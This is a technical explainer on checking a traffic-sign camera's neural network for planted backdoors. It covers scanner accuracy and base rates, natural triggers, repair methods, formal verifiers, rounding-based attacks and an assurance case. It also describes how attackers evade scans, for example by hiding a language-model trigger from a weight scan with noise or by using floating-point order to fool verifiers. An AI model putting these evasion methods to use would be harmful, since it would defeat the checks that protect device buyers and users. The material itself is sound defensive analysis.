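Many detectors learned the peculiarities of the networks in one round. NIST ran detectors from three image rounds on networks from the other rounds, and one team's detectors that had done well on the December 2020 networks did poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions from another team did very well on the published networks and poorly on the secret ones. Some later detectors worked across several rounds, so the problem isn't inevitable. Still, a supplier's claim that a scanner is 95% accurate means little unless the test networks resembled the one for sale.

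Weight analysis also gets weaker as networks grow. A large network has many spare weights, so an attacker can spread a backdoor across them in changes too small to stand out. Reese and colleagues show that detection fell with network size for one dataset and one type of trigger, but they caution that the designs differed in more than size. The camera's network is small, with 50,000 weights, which is an advantage, particularly if reading 22 kinds of sign takes up most of its capacity.

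The teams had to do a lot of work to adapt a method to another domain, even when the general idea stayed the same. A scanner designed for image networks often fails on language models, which take words instead of pixels.

Weaker backdoors, which work on only some of the inputs that contain the trigger, may be harder to detect. In one language-model round, top detectors with perfect scores reportedly fell to roughly random guessing in the worst case on 12 models with weaker backdoors. In another round, the median drop in score was reportedly under 0.05. With only 12 models, a few mistakes can change the score a lot, so the first result suggests a problem but doesn't reliably measure its size. A sticker that works half the time may still be enough for an attacker, since a camera takes many pictures of a passing car and the network could misread any of them.

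### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some false alarms point to a real weakness. A network may learn to associate cows with grass and then label almost anything on grass a cow. TrojAI's researchers call such shortcuts natural trojans, or natural backdoors. An attacker who discovers one can exploit it without having tampered with the network.

To see how serious these are, the programme's testers searched for harmful patches on the September 2022 traffic-sign networks, both clean and backdoored. The smallest patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like the planted triggers. In some searches on backdoored networks, the testers rediscovered the planted trigger, and they excluded those results. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked.

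A patch that works almost every time is therefore more likely to be a planted trigger, at least on networks like these. But the makers of these networks had trained them to resist adversarial examples, and *Pick your Poison* found nearly perfect natural triggers in other networks. A recovered trigger that works less often may still be a planted one. The Purdue team often recovered only an approximate copy of a planted trigger, which worked 50% to 70% of the time, while natural patches on object detectors could work more than half the time.

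When the company decides whether to trust its supplier, it matters whether a trigger was planted or is natural. Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to tell the two apart by comparing features inside the network. It identifies which features distinguish ordinary stop signs from ordinary speed-limit signs. If a recovered patch changes mostly those features, for example because it looks like a tiny speed-limit sign, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this step improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

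### What a scanner's verdict is worth

Half of the TrojAI networks had backdoors, but the share among networks for sale is probably much lower. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, and that a scanner detects 95% of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean networks. Out of 100,000 networks, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

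Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged networks (about 1.9%) have a backdoor, so a flag is a reason to investigate but not to accuse the supplier. Of the 94,910 cleared networks, 5 (about 0.005%) have a backdoor. If half of the networks had backdoors, as in TrojAI, 95% of the flags would be correct.

These error rates are also better than most of the image results. If the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow bell curves of equal width, a scanner that misclassifies 5% of each kind has an AUC of 0.99. A scanner with an AUC of 0.91 would misclassify about 17% of each kind, and only about 0.5% of the networks it flagged would have a backdoor.

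The 0.005% figure is correct only if the scanner detects 95% of the backdoors that attackers actually use, and researchers measured that rate on a particular collection of triggers and networks. If the scanner flags networks with a new kind of backdoor no more often than it flags clean ones, a network that passes the scan still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such a backdoor.

An attacker who can get a copy of the scanner can also test a network before delivering it and keep changing the backdoor until the network passes.

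The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is also a guess. If the company had reason to think that 1 in 10 networks from a certain supplier had backdoors, a flagged network would have a 68% chance of containing one, and a cleared network would have about a 0.6% chance. Evidence about the supplier can therefore matter as much as the scan.

### Trying to remove the backdoor

The company may want to repair a flagged network instead of discarding it. If trigger inversion has recovered the trigger, the usual repair is to add it to some clean pictures, keep their correct labels, and train the network on them. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes this as part of Neural Cleanse. This training teaches the network to ignore the yellow square, but according to the 2020 review, it works much less well if the recovered trigger differs from the real one.

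Other methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, such as those rarely active on clean pictures. Fine-tuning continues training on clean pictures in the hope that the backdoor fades, and fine-pruning combines the two. A TrojAI method called SEAM trains the network on clean pictures with random labels until it loses both its proper task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small number of correctly labelled pictures.

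TrojAI measured repairs with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before)

Suppose the yellow square fools the camera every time before the repair and 10% of the time afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary signs falls from 95% to 90%. The fidelity is then 0.9 × (90/95) ≈ 0.85, which seems high even though the square still fools the camera one time in ten.

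The research institute SRI compared pruning with its own method, PSMA, on traffic-sign networks. PSMA adds a second network that examines the values inside the first one while it runs. One version rejects suspicious pictures, and the other corrects the values so that the first network gives the right answer.

| Method | Attack success after repair | Accuracy, backdoored networks | Accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
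|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting values | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The final report also gives 0.94 for the last result. Pruning harmed the clean networks most, and at the base rate above, 98% of the flagged networks would be clean.

PSMA's better result depended on training data that a buyer rarely has. SRI trained it on 288 traffic-sign networks from an earlier round, half of them with known backdoors. PSMA also leaves the backdoor in the weights and only blocks its effect, so the camera would have to run a second program for every picture.

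Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. The testers could measure what remained of a backdoor because they had planted it and knew its trigger. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this. A network that ignores the recovered pattern may still respond to another one. Some backdoors also survive retraining on clean pictures, as the traffic-sign results in the last section showed.

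If the company does repair the network, it has a new network that nobody has approved. The assessor has to scan and test it again, convert it for the camera and record new hashes. Buying or training another network may be less work.

### Newer scanners and the attackers who know them

Several scanners published in 2026 need no collection of known backdoored networks, but they are for language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic, computed from the weights alone, that identifies one of the words or word fragments in the trigger. An attacker who knew which layers the scan covered could defeat it by leaving them out of the backdoor training and filling them with random noise of a suitable size. The scan recovered the trigger in none of the 16 models with attacks of this kind. In the eight models with noise, the backdoor still worked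 every time.

*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tested whether AI systems can inspect a model for backdoors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each received one complete model at a time, with no clean copy and no hint about the trigger, and could examine the weights and run the model. Both could identify edited models, and so could a small classifier based on five features of the weights. But all the edits came from one attack, applied to versions of three base models, so the result doesn't show how well the AI systems would find a different backdoor.

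False alarms remain a problem. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a first test of a scanner on three backdoored models and five clean ones. The scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them, though no harmful action to explain them. This is cautious, but a scanner that rarely labels a model "clean" is of little use to a buyer.

*LoRAScan* (2026) rejects suspicious prompts while a language model is in use. It scored 98.5% and 96.6% on its two measures in a test with 12,475 triggered prompts and as many clean ones. A filter like this could help if a scan has missed a backdoor, but LoRAScan works by detecting unusual activity in small add-on sets of weights, which the camera's network doesn't have.

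### One network and nothing to compare it with

The camera's maker has one network from one supplier, so it can't train a weight classifier in the usual way. It should first ask how the supplier made the network. If the supplier adapted a public network, the assessor can download the original and subtract its weights from the supplier's. The differences are much easier to search than the full set of weights, but they won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

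The last-layer test takes seconds and needs no other network, so it is worth running even though its threshold is uncertain. Trigger inversion also works on a single network, because it compares the classes with each other. The assessor needs a few hundred clean pictures and should repeat the search with different starting points, penalties and mask shapes. TrojAI's better scanners often judged the triggers they recovered with a classifier trained on many known networks, so a buyer without such a classifier should expect more false alarms than the programme's scores suggest.

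The search should also cover the converted network, since some backdoors appear only after quantisation. Rounding makes this harder, because a tiny change to a pixel often leaves an 8-bit network's scores unchanged, which gives the search no direction to follow. The assessor can instead turn the stored integers back into decimals, so that 46 becomes 0.230, and search the resulting network. That network has the camera's weights but slightly different arithmetic, so the assessor should then test the most successful patterns on the camera itself.

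With a network this small, the company could also make its own comparison set. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment with small networks that recognise clothing. Training a weight classifier on 20 of these networks was enough to reach an AUC above 0.95, and up to 0.99 even when the test networks had a different trigger. Training 20 networks for the camera, half of them with deliberate backdoors, might take a few weeks on one computer. The company would need its own clean, labelled pictures of signs. If it had enough of them, it could use one of the ten clean networks in the camera instead of the supplier's.

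## Proving properties of the network mathematically

Tests and scans can miss a backdoor because they cover only some of the pictures the camera might record. A mathematical proof can cover a whole region of pictures at once, including ones nobody has tested. Programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers.

### One picture and everything near it

Verifiers most often check a property called robustness. The assessor chooses a picture and a distance ε, and the verifier checks whether the network gives the same label to every picture within ε of it. A picture is commonly counted as within ε if none of its colour values differs from the original by more than ε.

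If ε is 2 brightness levels, each of the picture's 3,072 colour values can take five levels, so the region contains 5^3,072 pictures, or about 10^2,147. If the original picture shows a stop sign, a person would see the same stop sign in all of them. No test could try them all, but a verifier calculates with the whole range of each value instead of one picture at a time.

A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown" for a property. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. An adversarial search that returns "true" whenever it finds no picture that violates the property is also complete, but it isn't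 sound, because it may miss one. Soundness matters more to an assessor, since an "unknown" only wastes time.

### Bounds and cases

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each step in turn. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The second has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the calculation doesn't account for the two terms sharing their inputs, which means they can't both be large.

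Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second ReLU gives 0 and y is x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, the first ReLU gives 0 and y is x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. There are no other cases, so this proves the claim.

A verifier can sometimes avoid splitting by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

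y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because this method carries formulas, not just ranges, through the network. In larger networks the line bounds are usually too loose in places, so the leading verifiers combine the two methods. They compute line bounds for every layer, split the problem where those bounds are too loose, and bound each part again.

Splitting can take a very long time. A ReLU is undecided if its input is positive for some pictures in the region and negative for others, and n undecided ReLUs can require up to 2^n cases. The camera's network has 24,576 ReLUs. When ε is small, most of them are decided. For example, a ReLU whose input stays between 0.8 and 1.1 throughout the region is decided, because it always passes its input through unchanged. But even 50 undecided ReLUs could require 2^50 cases, which would take about 36 years at a million cases a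 second.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues describe a solver that puts off splitting. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), on convolutional networks, notes that the solver is only guaranteed to finish if it splits some ReLUs, but that in many cases it can finish without splitting.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. One run of the network can confirm that a given picture breaks the property. But nobody knows an efficient method that always finds such a picture or shows that none exists, and most experts believe there is no such method.

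*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that illustrates the difficulty. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester made them by turning 100 logic puzzles into ReLU networks. Each puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and the network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and computer scientists have spent decades looking for a method that is. Four verifiers still solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case and many actual problems are easier.

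The obstacle to proving properties of the camera's network is the computing time required, not undecidability. A question about programs is undecidable if no method can answer it for every program, even with unlimited time. The standard example is whether a program will ever stop. The camera's network always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs, so someone with unlimited time could settle any question about its answers.

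### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which verifiers attempt the same problems on computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Thirteen verifiers took part in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. But almost a third of the problems came from one set of very small networks with about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases).

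The table gives the winner's results on five other sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
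| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The aircraft networks show how much verifiers have improved. When researchers first worked on these problems, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

Proofs about VGG-16 are less impressive than the network's size suggests, because the difficulty of a proof also depends on the region of inputs it covers, and some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change. VGG-16 was also the largest network in the 2025 competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

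The traffic-sign results are the most discouraging for the camera's maker. The problems let every colour value change by a set amount, from 1 to 15 levels, and no verifier proved any of them. But these networks are unusual because most of their weights are reduced to +1 or −1, so an 8-bit network might do better.

Engineers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list several such networks that sort colour photographs into ten classes. The photographs are 32×32 pixels, the same size as the camera's pictures. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2 levels, classified 83.5% of the pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A road authority would probably not accept a camera that misread two signs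 in five, even if robustness could be proved for about a third of the signs.

Verifiers have bugs too. The competition's organisers recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13 verifiers. One had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Another had 94, and the winner had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none in the main track, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check. Until then, an assessor can run two unrelated verifiers and investigate any disagreement.

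### The rule that nobody can write

A verifier can check only properties that someone has written as formulas. The assessor wants to know whether the network has hidden functionality, and there is no agreed formula for that. A network without hidden functionality would do what its maker intended on every picture, which is to report a stop sign whenever a person would see one. The camera needs a neural network because nobody can express that condition as a formula. The formal checks of chip circuits had the same weakness, because someone first had to think of the right rule.

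Robustness is only a partial substitute. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network is robust, with an ε of 2 levels, around each of 10,000 test pictures. A yellow square of 3 × 3 pixels might change some of the values under it by 100 levels, putting the picture outside all 10,000 regions. The verifier could therefore prove robustness around every test picture even if the network had the yellow-square backdoor. Together, the regions contain about one in 10^5,247 of the pictures the camera could record. Nearly all the pictures outside them are meaningless noise, but every picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it is outside them too.

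The assessor could instead write a rule about stickers. For one picture of a stop sign, the rule would require the label to stay the same whatever the 27 values under a 3 × 3 patch, with the rest of the picture fixed. The patch has 900 possible positions, so at ten seconds per proof, checking them all would take two and a half hours. If every proof succeeded, no 3 × 3 sticker, including the striped squares that the colour-by-colour search missed, could change that picture's label. But the proofs would not cover a 4 × 4 sticker or a different photograph, and a network that had not been tampered with might fail because of a natural weak spot.

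Rules about physical changes are even harder to prove. In the indoor-object problems, a verifier has to show that the network gives the same label when the camera moves or turns slightly. The movements are, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or 1/4,000 of a degree, much less than a gust of wind would move a camera on a pole.

Proofs are more useful for networks with a few inputs that have a clear meaning. One set of problems in the competition uses controllers for physical systems, which take two to six measurements, such as position and speed. Engineers can write a rule about which states are unsafe, and the verifier checks it over the whole range of possible states. Ladner and colleagues point out that most other problems cover only small regions around sampled data, or part of the possible range. If a backdoor could make such a controller break the rule, the proof would fail, even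 if nobody suspected a backdoor.

Collins Aerospace submitted practical problems of this kind, using a network that estimates how long an aircraft part will last. The company regards such checks as a step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions. For example, its rules require the estimate to stay within a certain range when the inputs stay within theirs. Proving that a network meets these rules excludes particular kinds of misbehaviour, but not all.

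The competition's new format for writing properties can also describe two networks at once. An assessor could use it to ask whether the camera's 8-bit network chooses the same sign as the reference model throughout a region. A proof that it does would rule out a backdoor that quantisation activates within that region, but not one that both networks share.

Within the region it covers, a sound proof rules out even the signature backdoor that no practical test can find. If some picture in the region carried a valid signature and changed the label, the property would be false and a sound verifier could not prove it. The verifier would probably run out of time before disproving it, because finding a counterexample would mean forging a signature. The theorems by Goldwasser and colleagues limit this advantage. If a practical verifier could certify most honest networks of the kinds their white-box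 results cover, it could distinguish those networks from the backdoored ones, which is infeasible according to the theorems. For such networks, a practical verifier must therefore often return "unknown" even when nobody has tampered with them.

### The network in the proof and the network in the device

A valid proof of the right property may still not apply to the network as it runs on a device, because most verifiers model the network as computing with exact real numbers, whereas devices round their results.

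A 64-bit floating-point number holds 53 significant binary digits. Just above 2^53 (about nine quadrillion), it can represent only every second whole number, so adding 1 to 2^53 can give 2^53 again. Computed from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can therefore give 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. With 32-bit numbers, the same happens at 2^24, about 17 million.

The order in which a device adds numbers depends on the chip, the software library and even how many pictures it processes together. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next.

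Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit these differences. They started with a network that reads handwritten digits and added a neuron that sums a fixed list of very large and very small numbers. In exact arithmetic the sum is always the same, but on a real device it depends on the precision or the order of addition. One result leaves the network's answers alone, and another makes the network give wrong ones. The pictures need no trigger, because the computing environment is the trigger. (The compiler backdoor described earlier used much smaller rounding differences, together with a pattern in the picture.)

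They ran the networks that depend on order in eight environments, which were the combinations of two software libraries, an ordinary or a graphics processor, and one or ten pictures at a time. One of these networks, running on a graphics processor with PyTorch, read 98.11% of the digits correctly when it processed ten pictures at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

Szász and colleagues then tested the networks with eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test pictures. They counted a verifier as having caught the hidden behaviour if it failed to certify any of the pictures.

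| What activates the hidden behaviour | Where it appeared | Configurations that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Number precision (32-bit or 64-bit) | At the precision the attacker chose | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | None of the 8 | 0 of 10 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network never misbehaved in the tests. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complicated system might use, so a sound verifier should cover them all. The failure on precision is more serious, since a company can easily verify a network at one precision and install it at another. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, because those verifiers' methods don't guarantee them.

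An ordinary accuracy test on the finished device would expose these networks, because they get nearly every answer wrong. A careful attacker would have the environment trigger something less obvious, such as a response to a sticker. The camera has some protection because the company converts its network to 8 bits. If one weight in a layer were 2^24, adjacent 8-bit values would be about 132,000 apart, so every ordinary weight in that layer would round to zero. The attack is a greater danger to networks that stay in floating point.

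The competition's organisers have had trouble with rounding even without an attacker. They used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits very slightly, so one verifier could prove a property while another disproved it, and both results could count as correct. In 2026 they required the input to obey the limits exactly and checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't settle borderline cases for other devices.

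### Certificates that allow for rounding

Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the device still rounds. The proof has to include the device's rounding, and Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, presents a way to do this. It starts from a quick check based on a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast the gap between two scores can change as the picture changes. The check certifies a picture if

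gap > L × ε

for every competing label. In the earlier camera example, "stop" led the next sign by 6.8. If L is 4 and ε is 1.5, the gap can shrink by at most 6, and "stop" still wins.

Murray showed that this check can issue false certificates because it assumes exact arithmetic. A search on three ordinary image networks found no false certificates at the usual distances, and found them only at distances below about two millionths, which are far too small to matter.

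A dishonest supplier can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every value in a network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the layer after it. In exact arithmetic this hardly changes the network. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the small values that determine the answer get large rounding errors. The digit-reading network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the exact-arithmetic check certified 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures. For 24 of those, Murray found a picture within the certified distance that the network classified differently. In a similar test with small colour photographs, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

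Murray's own check requires the gap to exceed L × ε plus a limit on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the region. Such a limit can cover every order of addition. When a device adds n numbers, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1) × u × (the sum of their sizes), whatever the order, where u is 2^−53 for 64-bit numbers. For 2^53, 1 and −2^53, this gives about 2 × 2^−53 × 2^54 = 4. The true total is 1, so the limit allows any answer from −3 to 5, including the wrong answer of 0, and a check that used it would not accept the sum as reliable.

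The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It takes milliseconds per picture on an ordinary processor. On most of the networks tested, it certified almost as many pictures as before. It certified fewer on the network for colour photographs, but extra measurements before installation recovered most of the loss.

Murray's theory covers networks made of fully connected layers, so it does not cover the camera's step of keeping the largest value in each 2×2 block. A proof-checking program has confirmed the mathematics, apart from some standard facts that Murray assumed, but it has not confirmed the Python program that issues the certificates. The theory also assumes that the chip rounds by the usual standard. Some software replaces extremely small results with zero, and Murray extended the theory to that case only on paper.

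A verifier can also copy the device's arithmetic exactly. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds are sound if the verifier adds numbers in the same order and with the same precision and rounding as the device. This is realistic for a simple processor that always runs the same instructions. It doesn't work if the order is unknown or varies, and the researchers suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

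Some verifiers are already advertised as sound in floating point. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, is advertised as sound on ordinary processors, but no such claim is made for graphics processors. An assessor should ask whether such a claim covers the rounding in the finished device or only the verifier's own rounding. Similar claims were made for DeepPoly and DeepZ, and both missed the precision-based network.

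### Whole numbers on a small device

Integer arithmetic avoids much of this trouble. Szász and colleagues mention it as a promising alternative and cite 2023 work by Lohar and colleagues on quantisation with a bounded rounding error. Integer arithmetic also suits the camera, which already computes mainly with integers.

The order of addition doesn't matter if the chip has room for every sum along the way. For the camera's last layer, the assessor can prove by hand that the chip has enough room, whatever picture the camera records. If weights and features both lie between −127 and 127, no product is larger than 16,129 in magnitude, and 2,048 of them add up to at most about 33 million. A 32-bit integer can hold values up to about 2.1 billion, which leaves plenty of room for the bias.

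On a chip that adds in 16 bits, the largest possible value is 32,767, and the sum of three large products could exceed it. Some chips then stop at the maximum instead of overflowing, which makes the order of addition matter again. If the maximum were 100, then 80 + 50 − 40 would give 60, because 80 + 50 would be capped at 100, but 80 − 40 + 50 would give 90.

Between layers, the camera scales each sum down and rounds it to a whole number. The rounding changes the value by at most half a step. A verifier can allow for this by widening each range by half a step, or copy the rounding rule exactly. It should also start from the weights in the camera's finished file, not the 32-bit originals. Rounding the weights could shift a score by 5.1 in the earlier worst case, and a proof that had to allow for that shift would rarely succeed.

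Each method relies on the compiler and the chip in a different way.

| Method | What it assumes about the compiler | What it assumes about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier for exact arithmetic | The compiled network stays close to the exact formula | Rounding never changes an answer |
| Murray's check | It keeps the same layers and number format | It rounds every operation by the standard |
| Bounds in the device's own order | It always produces the order that the verifier used | It keeps to that order and rounds predictably |
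| Integer bounds | It uses the stated scaling and rounding between layers | It adds exactly and has room for every sum |

A malicious compiler or a hardware trojan can break any of these assumptions, and the proof would still be correct for the network it describes. The assumptions about integers are the easiest to check on the camera, because the verifier's version of the network predicts every score exactly. If the camera's score differs by even one unit, rounding can't be the cause, and the assessor has to find out whether the compiler, the chip or the verifier's description is wrong.

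## Combining the evidence into an assurance case

A proof about the camera's network assumes that the compiler and chip are free of malware, and a memory check assumes the same of the firmware. Each check relies on something that another check has to establish. The assessor therefore has to show how the results fit together, so that a buyer can see which claims the evidence supports and which are assumptions.

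### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence. Safety engineers in Europe have used such cases for decades, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021).

One claim might be that the weights in the camera's memory match the approved file. The evidence is a log of matching hashes, and the argument is that two different sets of weights practically never have the same hash. This argument relies on the assumption that the program computing the hash reports it correctly. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. An obvious one here is that malware could fake the log.

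The assessor can answer a defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the defeater open and tell the buyer about it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording each defeater's reasoning, assumptions and severity. The record matters most when someone dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer may want to check why.

Many engineers draw the case as a diagram. *SmartGSN* (2024) describes the most popular notation, in which rectangles hold the claims and parallelograms hold the reasoning that connects them. A table is enough for a device as small as the camera.

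*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for assuring a trained network that is part of a larger system. The method has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a ready-made pattern of claims, and they may have to return to an earlier stage if a result is bad. The top claim is that the network meets its safety requirements in a stated environment. AMLAS assumes that those requirements are the right ones, so engineers must show this in the assurance case for the whole system.

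AMLAS is a safety method, so the assessor has to add the threat of dishonest suppliers. The assessor also has to justify relying on tests and proofs. Test results count only if the test platform is close enough to the device in service, and proofs count only if the formal model behaves like the trained network. Hawkins and colleagues include both claims in their patterns but don't develop either. The claims matter here because many of the attacks on the camera, such as those using malicious quantisers, compilers and chips, exploit the difference between the network somebody examined and the one that runs.

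### The case for the camera

Suppose a road authority installs the camera at roadworks where the signs change during the day. The camera reads the current sign, and a separate small computer, the controller, broadcasts the reading to approaching vehicles. The most dangerous error is to broadcast a speed limit when the sign is a stop sign. The authority might therefore require that, in daylight, the camera never reports another sign for more than one second while a stop sign is in view.

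The assessor could support this requirement with six claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The camera starts the approved firmware | Attestation; flash memory read from outside | The vendor's own copy is clean | Someone infected the firmware while the vendor was building it |
| 2. The model file is a faithful conversion of the reference model | A second conversion gives the same bytes | The two sets of tools are independent | Both use the same malicious compiler |
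| 3. The weights stay unchanged in memory | ECC, repeated hashing, reloading | Malware can't predict or fake the checks | An attacker changes the weights between two checks |
| 4. The chip computes correctly | A second chip gives identical scores | The chips share no malicious circuit | A trojan waits for a trigger |
| 5. The network reads ordinary signs well enough | 10,000 independent test pictures | The test pictures resemble those in service | The weather or the signs change |
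| 6. The network has no hidden behaviour | Weight scans, trigger searches, proofs for some stickers | A backdoor would resemble those the searches can find | The supplier used a different kind |

The second claim has to cover more than the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who alters the wrapper code and settings supplied with a model, which signing and attestation rarely cover, without changing its weights. The camera needs a list that matches each of its 22 scores to the name of a sign. If an attacker swapped "stop" and "speed limit" in that list, the camera would confuse the two signs every time, but the hash of the weights would still be correct. The assessor should therefore hash every file that the software loads with the network.

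### What each check can detect

The next table compares the checks with the threats. "File hash" means comparing the installed model file with an independently converted copy. "Chip inspection" includes power measurements and formal checks of the circuit, while "proof" means a proof about the network.

| Threat | Attestation | File hash | Memory re-hash | Chip inspection | Behaviour tests | Weight scan | Proof |
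|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected firmware | May detect | Cannot see | May detect | Cannot see | May detect | Cannot see | Cannot see |
| Code in the model file | May detect | May detect | Cannot see | Cannot see | Cannot see | Cannot see | Cannot see |
| Hidden payload | May detect | May detect | Cannot see | Cannot see | May detect | May detect | Cannot see |
| Altered conversion | Cannot see | Detects | Cannot see | Cannot see | May detect | May detect | May detect |
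| Bit flips | Cannot see | Cannot see | Detects | Cannot see | May detect | Cannot see | Cannot see |
| Hardware trojan | Cannot see | Cannot see | Cannot see | May detect | May detect | Cannot see | Cannot see |
| Trained-in backdoor | Cannot see | Cannot see | Cannot see | Cannot see | May detect | May detect | May detect |

Only two of the 49 entries are marked "detects", and both have conditions. For one, the second conversion must use independent tools and be reproducible. For the other, a flipped bit must stay flipped until the next hash.

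Attestation and file hashes can reveal malicious code or a payload added after approval, but not one that was already in the approved file.

Behaviour tests may detect six of the seven threats, but a careful attacker can design any of the six to pass them.

### A claim the assessor can sign

If every check goes well, the assessor could sign this statement:

> This camera loaded the vendor's approved firmware and the approved model file when it last started. Two independent sets of tools produced that file from the reference model. We are 95% confident that the camera makes a serious mistake on at most 3 in 10,000 pictures of the kind we tested.

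The evidence doesn't support this one:

> This camera contains no malware, and its network has no hidden behaviour.

The vendor's approved firmware may itself be infected, and the image sensor may run firmware that nobody has measured. None of the checks for the network, in the last row of the table, is sure to find a backdoor. Repairing the network wouldn't prove that a backdoor is gone either. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which is about AI systems that write software, lists verifiable evidence of backdoor removal as a goal for future research.

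The assessor can still report a search that found nothing. For example, the report could state, "We tried 3 × 3 stickers in 64 colours, in every position, on one picture of each sign, and none changed the answer." This is true and useful, and the buyer can also see from it that nobody tried striped stickers.

Any such statement goes out of date when the camera changes. AMLAS requires engineers to repeat its deployment stage for every update to the network. After a firmware update, engineers need to check the first claim again, and the new firmware could also affect the third and fourth.

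### Why the results can't simply be multiplied

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of backdoors. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of them. But if a malicious compiler adds 5% of the backdoors, and all three checks examine the network before compilation, they will all miss that 5%. Their combined miss rate is then at least 5%, which is 50 times the rate for independent checks. An attacker who knows this can escape all three checks every time by adding the backdoor through the compiler.

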